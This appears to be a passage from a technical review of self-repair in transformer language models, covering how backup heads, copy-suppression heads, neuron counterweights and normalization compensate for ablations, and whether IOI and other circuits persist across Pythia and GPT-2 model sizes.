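| Study | What the researchers changed | Score | Contribution of normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | One head, given its output on other text | Logit of the correct token | Around 30% of the head's direct effect |
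| Gupta and colleagues | Leading retrieval heads, set to zero or scaled down | Logit difference between two names | About 3% to 18% of total repair in six Pythia models |
| Ahmad and colleagues | One or two neurons, moved toward their value for the opposite answer | Logit difference between "true" and "false" | At most 4.5% of the change in one later neuron's contribution |

Rushing and Nanda calculated the 30% figure by dividing the repair due to normalization by the head's original direct effect on each token. They counted negative results as 0% and anything above 100% as 100%, then averaged. The averages were near 30% for many layers in most of the models. This figure is a share of the head's original contribution, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of self-repair. If a head added 1.0 and the model restored 0.6, of which 0.3 came from normalization, normalization restored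 30% of the contribution but supplied half of the repair. The cap also affects the result, because on many tokens normalization restored more than the head had contributed. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists and matters, not as a precise measurement.

Ahmad and colleagues asked models to judge whether statements were true or false. They altered the neurons that accounted for most of the verdict and measured how a later neuron's contribution changed. They then calculated how much of that change could be explained by the rescaling that normalization performs, using one later neuron in each of three models and 50 pairs of statements per model. Rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change, and in half the cases it would have moved the neuron's contribution in the opposite direction. Some neurons switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it, which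 rescaling alone cannot cause, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign.

The two estimates differ partly because the interventions differed. Ahmad and colleagues moved a neuron's activation toward its value for the opposite answer, and sometimes well past it, rather than deleting anything. This can make the final vector longer. They note that deleting a component tends to shorten the vector, and that their result does not carry over to deletion. The task matters too, because a true-or-false judgment is naturally scored by the difference between two logits, which removes most of the boost from normalization.

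The largest difference may be what each study measured. Rushing and Nanda measured normalization's effect on the model's output, where it enlarges the whole logit, while Ahmad and colleagues measured its effect on a single neuron's contribution. A 2% increase in scale adds 0.3 to a logit of 15, but only 0.02 to a neuron that contributes 1.0. In the same model, normalization could therefore restore a good part of the correct token's logit while explaining almost none of the change in any particular neuron.

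The results from Gupta and colleagues help separate these explanations. They measured the model's whole output and mostly used zero ablation, the method that changed the scale most in Rushing and Nanda's example. If the intervention and the unit explained the whole gap, normalization should have supplied a large share of the repair. In GPT-2 XL it supplied only about 0.14 of the 0.97 logits restored after the loss of ten heads, and its share in the Pythia models was also modest. Scoring by the logit difference therefore seems to account for a good part of the gap, although the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Gong and colleagues also found that holding GPT-2 small's normalization fixed made the backup heads of the IOI task stand out more clearly, so rescaling cannot be what makes those heads look like backups.

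All of these estimates use direct effects calculated with LayerNorm's scale held fixed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares that calculation with the true direct effect, found by subtracting a head's output from the final vector and normalizing again. The two differed by an average of about 49% of the true effect in a model with LayerNorm, and matched exactly in a version of the model without it.

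## Is compensation a reaction to damage or an effect already present before it?

After researchers ablate an attention head, backup heads add more to the answer's score, while copy-suppression heads and some neurons subtract less. These changes could be recruited compensation, in which a spare component does little until a primary component fails and then switches on. They could also be standing compensation, in which the spare component always responds to the primary component's signal, contributing less when the signal is strong and more when it is weak. Ablation would then only move the signal to the weak end of its range.

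The model's weights stay the same during an ablation, so on both readings each component computes the same function of its input before and after. The disagreement is about the shape of that function. McGrath and colleagues illustrate it with two toy functions. Let u be what a primary component contributes in the undamaged model, x what it contributes now, and f what another component adds in response. Scaled to the 70% repair that they measured, the functions are:

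standing: f = −0.7x

recruited: f = 0 if x = u, and 0.7u otherwise

Ablation sets x to zero. The standing component goes from −0.7u to 0 and the recruited one from 0 to 0.7u, so both restore 0.7u. In either case, plotting the repair against the size of the loss, with one point per prompt, gives a straight line with a slope of 0.7. The roughly linear relationship in the hydra effect study is therefore consistent with both readings. To distinguish them, researchers have to weaken the primary component gradually on the same prompt.

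### Ablations as doses

Ahmad and colleagues did this with their true-or-false task in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted, as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" do. For each model, they kept only the pairs it judged correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. Their score was the average logit of the right verdict's spellings ("true", "True" and so on) minus the average for the wrong verdict's.

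One or two MLP neurons in each model accounted for just over half of this score. In Llama it was a single neuron in layer 18. Giving that neuron the value it took on the other statement in the pair cut the score, summed over both statements, from 7.78 to 3.67. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core, and they measure any interference with a core neuron as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value the experimenter gives the neuron, m is the midpoint between its normal values on the two statements, and Δ is its normal value on the other statement minus its normal value on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to m, so its value no longer distinguishes the two statements, and a dose of −1 gives it the other statement's value.

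Take an invented neuron with a value of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so that m is 4. The usual ablations then give these doses:

| What the experimenter does | New value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Swaps in the other statement's value | 2 or 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Mean ablation, with an average of 5 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
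| Resample ablation, with a value from another true statement | 6 | 1 | −1 |

Zero ablation pushes this neuron past its normal value for a false statement. This reverses the signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one, so the signal is not removed. Zero would be neutral only if it were the midpoint between the neuron's normal values for true and false statements.

Mean ablation comes closer to a dose of 0, as long as the average covers equal numbers of true and false statements. But the formula divides by Δ, so a small mismatch becomes a large dose when a neuron's two values are close together. Ahmad and colleagues found mean-ablation doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which statement the replacement comes from. When the set of statements is balanced, about half the replacements leave the signal roughly intact and the other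 half invert it. Some of the noise in resample ablation may therefore be variation in the dose.

### The straight-line response

The researchers next measured how directions in later parts of the model responded to each dose. A direction is a finer unit than a head or layer. It is a fixed vector that a component writes into the residual stream, scaled by a number that depends on the input. Each MLP neuron has one, and an attention head's output can be split into many. The researchers chose directions whose weights raise or lower the output scores of words related to truth, such as "true", "lie" or "wrong". 81 of these directions came after the core and could respond to it.

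To measure a direction's contribution at a given dose, they replaced its activation with the one it had on the other statement, where the core received the same dose. The contribution E is the amount by which this lowered the score. It is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, they found that E follows a straight line:

E = own + γλ

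The constant, own, is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal about the verdict, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ, which is the same for both, measures how strongly the direction responds to the core. If γ is negative, the direction contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call the direction a counterweight. If γ is positive, the direction passes the core's signal on, and they call it a relay.

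One counterweight is neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma. Its constant averages about −0.22 and its slope is about −0.73. In the undamaged model, where the dose is 1, it contributes −0.22 − 0.73 = −0.95, which opposes the right verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes −0.22, and at −1 it contributes −0.22 + 0.73 = 0.51. On the standing reading, the same constant and slope produce all three values, and only the dose changes. A researcher who compared only the values at doses of 1 and −1 would see the contribution switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and might conclude that the neuron had taken over the core's function.

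Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it on doses of 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at the test doses, depending on the model. At doses below −1, the response leveled off and the lines no longer fit.

The weights also help predict the size of the slope. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector the core writes aligns with the vectors each direction reads. This alignment, calculated without running the model, had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of γ. It roughly ranks the directions but doesn't give the value or sign of γ, so it cannot distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also omits any influence that acts by changing where a head attends.

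Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition that was there all along.

### What would separate the two readings?

A head whose contribution follows a straight line can still contribute little before damage and a lot afterwards. A backup head that follows E = 0.7 − 0.6λ, for example, contributes 0.1 in the undamaged model and 0.7 when the dose reaches 0. By the definition above it is a counterweight, although it supports the answer throughout. Gong and colleagues found that the IOI backup heads rank near the bottom of GPT-2 small's heads when ablated one at a time and near the top after the name-mover heads are removed. Either a line like this or a switch could produce that pattern.

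The readings predict different values at intermediate doses. A switch that flips at a dose of 0.2 would leave the head at 0.1 when the dose is 0.5, whereas the line predicts 0.4. Ahmad and colleagues' measurements at 0.5 and −0.5 were usually close to the line, which counts against a sharp switch that flips at the same dose on every prompt.

The linear fit doesn't rule out switches altogether, because the lines were fitted to averages over hundreds of prompts. Suppose the backup head jumps from 0.1 to 0.7 on every prompt, but at a different dose each time, spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a dose of 0.5, it has switched on for half of the prompts, so its average contribution is 0.4, exactly on the line. Excluding this would require looking at the response on individual prompts.

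The test doses also lie between the doses used for fitting, so any smooth curve would have predicted them fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues checked this and found that joining neighboring measurements with straight segments predicted the new points with about a quarter of their line's error, on the measure they used. A parabola did better still. The average response is therefore smooth and slightly curved, and a line approximates it well.

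We also can't determine from the weights whether compensation is a reaction to damage or an effect already present before it. A component that switches on when the core's signal disappears has to read that signal too, so we would expect its weights to align with the core in either case.

Strengthening the primary's signal would be a more telling test than weakening it. At a dose of 1.5, a backup head that follows the line would contribute −0.2 and oppose the answer, while a switch that responds only to missing signal would stay at 0.1. Ahmad and colleagues used no doses above 1, but Patrawala and colleagues went up to twice the normal strength when they varied one layer's output and measured the next layer's correction. The correction changed almost linearly with the strength of that output, and in some layers it turned to support once the output was removed completely. When Rushing and Nanda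 fed head 21.1 its own output, its contribution fell in proportion to how much they added. Both results favor standing compensation. But Patrawala and colleagues measured only the direction of a layer's output, not its effect on the answer, and they caution that the support seen after complete removal may come from a different mechanism.

A component would be evidence for recruitment if it did not respond to small changes in the primary's signal when that signal was near its normal strength, but contributed once the signal was gone. Ahmad and colleagues call this genuine gating and say their results do not rule it out.

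### The test on the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already assigned roles to the heads. They treated name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and used pairs of IOI prompts with the two names swapped. Ten heads of interest are in layers 10 and 11, late enough to respond to the core. Seven of them followed the straight line, all with negative slopes.

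Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. Head 10.7 is a copy-suppression head, so it was never doubted that it suppressed "Mary" before any damage. The experiment is therefore most convincing for the kind of component where the view that the effect is already present before damage had the most support.

The evidence on backup heads is more mixed. Four of the six original backup heads in these layers followed the line, with small slopes. The other two, 10.1 and 10.6, did not respond measurably, although they are among the backup heads that most resemble name-mover heads. They might have responded if the core had also included name-mover head 10.0, as the original ablation did. The count also depends on the procedure, since all ten heads had reliable slopes with the reference values from the true-or-false task, though the lines predicted new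 doses less well. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar split in Pythia, where copy-suppression heads responded to the direct input from the retrieval heads but backup heads did not.

Only negative name-mover head 11.10 had a clearly curved response, with its contribution first falling and then rising as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it was receiving the core's signal mainly through head 10.7, which was also changing. When they included 10.7 in the core, the response of 11.10 became a straight line and its slope nearly quadrupled. A curved response therefore does not prove that a component switches on at some level of damage, because a change in another component between it and the primary can also produce a curve.

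The evidence that compensation is present before damage comes mainly from one task, in which the model gives a one-word verdict at a single position, and from directions chosen because a person could make sense of their vocabulary. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays might be quite different for directions chosen another way. The linear law also holds only for doses between −1 and 1, so it does not cover many of the real ablations it is meant to explain. Mean ablation of name-mover head 9.6 falls outside that range on 40% of the IOI pairs, compared with 8% for 9.9.

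There is good evidence that the compensating effect is already present before damage for copy suppression and for many of the neurons in the true-or-false task. It is not yet known whether this is also true of backup heads.

### Did dropout train models to repair themselves?

No one ablates a model's heads in normal use, so it's puzzling that training produces components that make up for missing ones. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which trains a network to work with parts missing.

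Dropout during training can make a model more tolerant of losing attention heads. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) switches off whole heads at random while training translation models, and reports that these models lost less translation quality when heads were later pruned. Ordinary dropout is milder because it removes individual numbers rather than whole heads. The pruning test also measured only translation quality, so the work may have been spread more evenly across heads, without any head contributing more after others were removed.

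Dropout is not necessary for compensation, though, as the hydra effect in Chinchilla showed. *Copy Suppression* also reports copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, but the examples are weaker than in GPT-2. Dropout may explain this gap, but so may other differences between the models. For example, GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, while Pythia uses separate ones.

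Results on neighboring layers suggest the opposite. The two model families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic correction between neighbors were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, and they tentatively connect this to the dropout that both use. If they are right, dropout may encourage some forms of compensation and discourage others. None of these studies tested this directly by training two language models that differ only in whether they use dropout and comparing their self-repair.

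McGrath and colleagues suggest a variant that doesn't depend on dropout. Training adjusts all the weights at once, so an update may occasionally break a component accidentally. Coping with this "natural dropout" would then help the model during training, even if it is useless afterwards. They present this as conjecture, and it remains untested.

If compensation is already present before damage, however, training need not have prepared the model for damage. We would instead need to explain why components respond to each other this way in an intact model.

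### Iterative inference

One answer is that each layer treats the residual stream as a rough guess at the next word and tries to improve it. Rushing and Nanda call this the iterative inference hypothesis and explain self-repair as a side effect of it:

1. An early component writes a signal that a task needs doing, such as copying a name.
2. Several later heads are able to do it. The first one to read the signal copies the name and also signals that the task is done.
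3. Later heads read the second signal and hold back.
4. If an experimenter removes the first head, the task remains undone, so a later head does it.

In this account, no head is a spare. This is consistent with the IOI backup heads sometimes moving names on ordinary text without any ablation. It is also consistent with the heads that contribute less when they receive their own output, since they behave as if their input showed that the task was already done. However, other heads contribute more under the same treatment, and some show a mix of both effects.

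In one experiment, backup heads began to copy names after receiving the name-mover heads' input. Rushing and Nanda point out that moving this input forward is equivalent to zero-ablating every attention head and MLP layer in between, so the copying could be a reaction to that damage rather than to a shared signal that the task needs doing.

The hypothesis also fits poorly with circuits whose steps depend on one another. In the IOI task, the name-mover heads need the S-inhibition heads to act first, so a later layer cannot easily replace any stage at any time. Previous-token and induction heads, which seem to go unrepaired, raise a similar problem. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks are so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, while others are too complex for several heads to duplicate.

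Patrawala and colleagues have a related hypothesis, that one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the "202" that ends "1,808,202", for example, one layer might produce features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They examined how a layer responds to small changes in its input and found that it cancels some parts of the previous layer's output almost completely and amplifies others. This fits selective removal better than a general weakening of the whole output. Correction also appeared gradually during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, an open model, it was absent 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%. But the researchers did not test whether the canceled parts were features that didn't fit the context.

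### Correcting predictions that are too strong

A narrower explanation is that some components exist to limit the effects of others. Gupta and colleagues propose that copy suppression developed to correct predictions that earlier layers make too strong. However, their evidence from training is only correlational, and the excess strength they describe disappears when the answer is scored differently.

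*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) provides more direct evidence that suppression can develop as a correction. It tracked the IOI task through the training of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. All three preferred the wrong name for a time early in training. After 2,000 training steps, the smallest model favored "Mary" over "John" on only 32% of prompts, well below chance, even though its predictions on ordinary text were improving. The same dip appeared in nine further training runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights.

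Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to heads that copy the repeated name. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the logit difference improved in all three models. When they gave the heads a different name to read at the first mention of "John", the heads' contribution shifted toward that name, as we would expect from copying.

The head that later does most to suppress "John" was almost inactive at this point. In the smallest model, it gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". A thousand steps later it gave 85%, and by then the model had begun to recover. The researchers copied this head's weights from the end of training into the early model, leaving everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, about 35% of the total improvement over training. Equivalent transplants produced 68% of the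 improvement in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the largest.

So the excessive copying came first, and learning to suppress it fixed a real error. Suppression is therefore useful in an undamaged model, and it can arise without training that prepares the model for missing heads. But the head that Dahiya and Blondin transplanted lowers the score of the wrong name, while the copy-suppression heads involved in self-repair lower the score of the right one. The experiment shows how the first kind of suppression arises, and it applies to self-repair only by analogy. They also did not ablate the copying heads at the end of training to see whether the suppressing head then subtracts less.

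The order of events also doesn't prove that the copying caused the suppression. Dahiya and Blondin note that suppression may become useful only once there is something to suppress, but that the training data could also produce this order. They suggest testing this by changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

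## Do larger models use the same primary circuit?

On simple tasks, models up to about 3 billion parameters mostly use the same primary circuit as smaller ones. The best evidence comes from the IOI task, which larger Pythia and GPT-2 models solve in much the same steps as small ones. But the heads that carry out each step differ between models and can change as a single model trains. How much each type of head contributes can also differ. If name-mover heads supply most of the answer in one model and half of it in another, ablating them will do different amounts of harm, even if neither model repairs any of the damage.

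### Three senses of "same"

Models of different sizes can share an algorithm, performing the same steps in the same order. For the IOI task, the steps are detecting the repeated name, steering attention away from it and copying the other name. Models can also share types of head, such as heads that pass the test for name-movers, and a division of labor, in which each type of head contributes a similar fraction of the result.

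Models that follow the same algorithm don't always have the same types of attention heads, and vice versa. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads both detect repeated names, so some models follow the IOI algorithm with only one of the two types. Others have every type but favor "Mary" mainly by lowering the score of "John".

### Four tasks in the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues compared circuits across the Pythia suite on four tasks:

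| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" |
| Gendered pronouns | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" |

They tested performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion. For each model they used 154 checkpoints, copies saved at different points in training. All but the smallest model ended up performing about equally well, so any differences between their circuits are not due to larger models being better at the tasks.

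The search works on the connections between components. Each prompt has a corrupted version that calls for a different answer, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Corrupting thousands of connections one at a time would take too long, so the method (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG) estimates the effect of each one:

estimated effect ≈ (a′ − a) · g

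Here a is the sending component's output on the original prompt and a′ is its output on the corrupted one. The gradient g measures how sensitive the model's error is to the receiving component's input, averaged over several points between the two prompts. The researchers rank the connections by the size of this estimate. They then look for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that retains at least 80% of the model's performance when every other connection carries its corrupted value.

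Models of different sizes developed the same types of head at similar points in training. Most had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or as each model learned the IOI task.

Individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". It lost this role late in training, just as head 11.0 took it on. The model's performance did not fall. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may have helped, but training was changing the weights throughout, so other heads could have learned these roles that way instead.

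### How much of the IOI circuit persists?

To find out whether the algorithm survived these changes, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step came from heads of the expected types. For each step, they used path patching to calculate

share = total effect size of the identified heads / total effect size of all heads

where effect size ignores whether a head helps or hurts. They calculated three shares:

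1. The name-mover and copy-suppression heads' share of the direct effect on the logit difference.
2. The S-inhibition heads' share of the effect on the name-mover heads.
3. The induction and duplicate-token heads' share of the effect on the S-inhibition heads.

The researchers identified the heads separately at each checkpoint. A name-mover head, for example, had to copy more than 10% of the names in a test based on its weights. For an S-inhibition head, removing its information about position had to lower the logit difference and shift the name-mover heads' attention from "Mary" to "John". The standard was looser for heads in the third step, which needed only an above-average score for induction or for attending to duplicates.

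In every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the first share was above 70% and the other two were generally above 50%. All three stayed roughly constant after the circuit formed, even when individual heads lost their roles. This is good evidence that the algorithm and most of the types of head persist. Other mechanisms could still contribute, though, because unidentified heads could account for up to 30% of the last step and about half of each earlier step.

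The shares are less informative about how much each type of head contributes. Suppose that name-mover heads supply 60% of the direct effect and copy-suppression heads 20%, for a combined share of 80%. If the two figures were reversed in a larger model, the combined share would still be 80%, but ablating the name-mover heads would remove only a third as much of the direct effect.

The third share obscures a similar difference. All the models detect the repeated name, but the larger ones have duplicate-token heads in their IOI circuits and Pythia-160M does not.

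Copy-suppression heads also behave differently in the two models. In GPT-2 small they lower the score of "Mary", the right answer, while in Pythia they lower the score of "John", which helps the model. Tigges and colleagues explain that both names already have high scores when these heads act, and that the heads lower the one that occurs more often. A head that lowers "John" isn't suppressing "Mary", so it can't compensate for damage by suppressing "Mary" less. The same type of head can therefore contribute to self-repair in one model and not in another.

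### Why a larger circuit need not mean more backup

Larger models needed more components to reach the 80% threshold. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. With only six model sizes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the greater-than correlation does.

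Tigges and colleagues averaged circuit size over all checkpoints, including early ones when the model could not yet do the task and its circuit meant little. They also counted the circuit's components without dividing by the total number in the model, so part of the growth may reflect that larger models usually have more heads.

Even a reliable increase in circuit size would not show that larger models have more backup. For example, two hypothetical models could both have a logit difference of 5. In the smaller model, five heads contribute 1.0 each, so four of them reach the 80% threshold. In the larger one, fifty heads contribute 0.1 each, so reaching it takes forty. The larger model's circuit has ten times as many heads, but if no head changes its output when another is removed, self-repair is zero in both models.

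Suppose the smaller model also had ten backup heads that stayed dormant until something failed. Its circuit would still have four heads, because the backups contribute nothing in the undamaged model. Circuit size measures how widely a model spreads its work when nothing is broken. Tigges and colleagues suggest that circuits grow because more heads take on the same roles in larger models, which would be parallel redundancy rather than backup.

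### The GPT-2 family

Wang and colleagues took only a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) traced the full IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium, again by path patching backwards from the output. They found the same sequence, in which duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name, three inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 pass this on, and a larger group of mover heads in layers 14 to 19 copies the other name.

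The heads' roles differ between the two models, however. In GPT-2 medium, the head with the largest effect on the logit difference is 19.1, a negative mover head. It attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of "Mary". Removing only the positive mover heads from GPT-2 medium would therefore leave its most important head in place.

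Merullo and colleagues also found that the heads controlling head 19.1's attention are mostly different from those that steer the positive mover heads. Similarly, in the Pythia-160M circuit, the name-mover heads rely on the S-inhibition heads but the copy-suppression heads do not. So the GPT-2 medium circuit follows the old algorithm but adds a second route to the answer, which directly lowers the model's score for "John".

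Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the circuit does anything besides the IOI task. They gave GPT-2 medium a list of three colored objects and asked for the color of one of them. The circuits for the two tasks contained 32 heads in total, and 25 were in both, including most of the mover heads. The inhibition heads were active but not useful, because they spread their attention over all the colors. The model was right only 49.6% of the time, but accuracy rose to 93.7% when the researchers forced the inhibition heads and head 19.1 to attend to the two wrong colors. The mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colors, as expected from the IOI circuit. The link between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works the same way outside the IOI task.

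The two tasks seem to share fewer heads in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task in the two biggest GPT-2 models. Five heads were on both lists in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of the top ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL behaved as mover heads on both tasks, and a fifth behaved as a negative mover head. Mover heads therefore persist in the larger model, although different heads matter most for each task. In these two models, they analyzed only the last step of the circuit, so their results don't show whether the earlier steps persist too.

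### A task that small models cannot do

A different problem arises when smaller models can't do the task being studied. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to study circuits in a much larger model, examined how a Chinchilla model with 70 billion parameters answers multiple-choice exam questions. The model chose the correct letter 68% of the time. Chinchilla models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, no better than guessing among four options.

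The 7-billion-parameter model scored 32% when the researchers compared the full text of the answers instead of the letters, so it had some of the relevant knowledge but lacked a way to turn an answer into a letter. On an artificial test that required choosing the right letter but no knowledge, only the largest model beat chance. The smaller models therefore have no circuit to compare with the one in the largest.

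In that model, 45 of about 5,200 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. The "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output, were the most informative. They depend on "content gatherer" heads, which move information from the text of the right answer to the last position in the prompt.

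Chinchilla's circuit resembles the one GPT-2 medium uses to answer questions about colored objects. In GPT-2 medium, a few heads gather information about which object the question is about, and mover heads then copy its color. Merullo and colleagues named the first group content gatherers, after the heads in Chinchilla. The two models differ about 200-fold in size, but their tasks also differ, so the similarity is not evidence that one circuit persists as models grow.

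Comparing heads by type also depends on how well the type describes what a head does. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the answer labels A, B, C and D with random letters, their explanation of how the correct-letter heads choose where to attend held only in part. When the labels were numbers, these heads did not seem to contribute at all. Two heads of the same type may therefore behave alike on the prompts used to classify them but differently on others.

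Lieberum and colleagues also found that the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They could not explain this, but suspected that backup behavior was distorting some of their other results.

### Does a circuit stay the same within one model?

Comparing circuits across model sizes assumes that each model has a well-defined circuit for the task. Two 2026 studies tested this assumption by comparing circuits within the same model.

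Li and Subramani examined whether a model uses the same components from one example to the next, using six tasks and five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples, they took the highest-scoring 10% of heads and MLP layers as that example's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as all components that appeared in at least half of the example circuits, and asked how much of each example's circuit the task's circuit covered.

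With EAP-IG, the method that Tigges and colleagues used, the median was 88.6%, but it was only 3.9% when the units were individual MLP neurons. A second search method gave 78.4% and 4.5%. The heads and layers involved in a task are largely the same from one input to the next, but the neurons are not. Findings of stability across model sizes concern heads and layers, so they could hold even if the neurons inside those layers worked quite differently.

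High reuse can also be uninteresting, because the circuits may consist largely of components that every task needs. Li and Subramani found this when they ablated each task's circuit and compared the damage with that from ablating the other tasks' circuits. For circuits found with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage on average. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers.

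This hardly affects the IOI results from Pythia, because Tigges and colleagues tested what the heads do and traced how they influence one another. It weakens the evidence from the pronoun and agreement tasks, for which they checked only that MLP layers dominate the circuit, as other researchers had found in other models. If MLP layers dominate the circuits for many unrelated tasks, their dominance in both a small and a large model is weak evidence that the two solve a particular task in the same way.

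Consistency may also decline with training. In OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, circuit reuse across examples peaked within the first 32 billion training tokens and then fell. A model's typical circuit can therefore stay the same while more of the computation on each example happens outside it.

### Different circuits, same computation

The connections in a circuit are much less stable than its components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched repeatedly for circuits in five Pythia models. The models' task was to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. Given "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C", a model should predict "D". The researchers kept this rule fixed and varied how common the words were in the training data. They used four levels of frequency and a mixture, with three fresh sets of prompts for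 each, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in all.

Their search method, ACDC, tests each connection in turn by resample ablation and removes it if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold. The table shows how much the resulting circuits overlap. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over repeated searches at the same word frequency. The strict core contains only connections found under all five conditions.

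| Model | Possible connections | Overlap between repeated searches | Circuit's accuracy kept by the strict core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 0.80 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 0.59 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 0.45 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 0.48 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 0.39 | 14% |

The circuits found for one task in the larger models differed in structure but were interchangeable. A circuit found with one set of prompts had 99% to 102% of the original accuracy on another set of the same frequency. Connections that the search selected for only one condition improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Connections found under at least three of the five conditions were enough to close at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit in every model except the smallest.

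Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized pairing, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. The circuits in these six models were not interchangeable, and connections found only for one rule did not help with the other.

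These results make the changes in circuit membership that Tigges and colleagues saw during training harder to interpret. They ran a new search at every checkpoint, so some of the change may have come from the search rather than the model. Head 4.6 is an exception, because its loss of the name-mover role shows up directly in its weights.

Tigges and colleagues found that the set of components in a circuit changed less between checkpoints in larger models, whereas repeated searches found less consistent sets of connections. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head belonged to the strict core. When Bayat Makou and colleagues restored every outgoing connection of the core's components in that model, the core's accuracy rose by 85 percentage points. This is a generous test because it puts back many connections that the search had removed, but the result suggests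 that the searches differ mostly in which routes between the same components they keep.

Bayat Makou and colleagues take the shrinking strict core as a sign that larger models have more redundant pathways. The table partly supports this. Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B have similar numbers of possible connections, as do Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, and in both pairs the larger model has less overlap and a weaker strict core. But the threshold for removing a connection was 2.5 times as high for the larger model in each pair. A higher threshold lets the search remove more connections, which could explain some of the difference.

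The circuits may also be different samples from one computation spread over many connections, in which case none of them is a spare. To find out, researchers would have to remove one circuit and test whether another still works. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not do this for the alternative circuits they found.

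## Does compensation grow with model size?

Larger Pythia models have more heads that respond to damage, roughly in proportion to their total number of heads, but they repair a smaller share of the damage. Gupta and colleagues removed contributions of about 0.8 logits from each of six Pythia models on the IOI task. The three smaller models restored all of the loss, while the three larger ones restored between about a third and just under half. The damage was similar at every size, unlike in Rushing and Nanda's comparison of models on ordinary text. But the result comes from one task and mostly from one family of models.

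### Removing induction heads

One way to look for spare components is to remove the most obvious ones and see how much of an ability remains. Wang did this in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* with induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed its earlier occurrence. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. A model cannot predict random tokens the first time, but it can copy them the second time, so the measure of copying was

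induction gain = average loss on the first block − average loss on the second block

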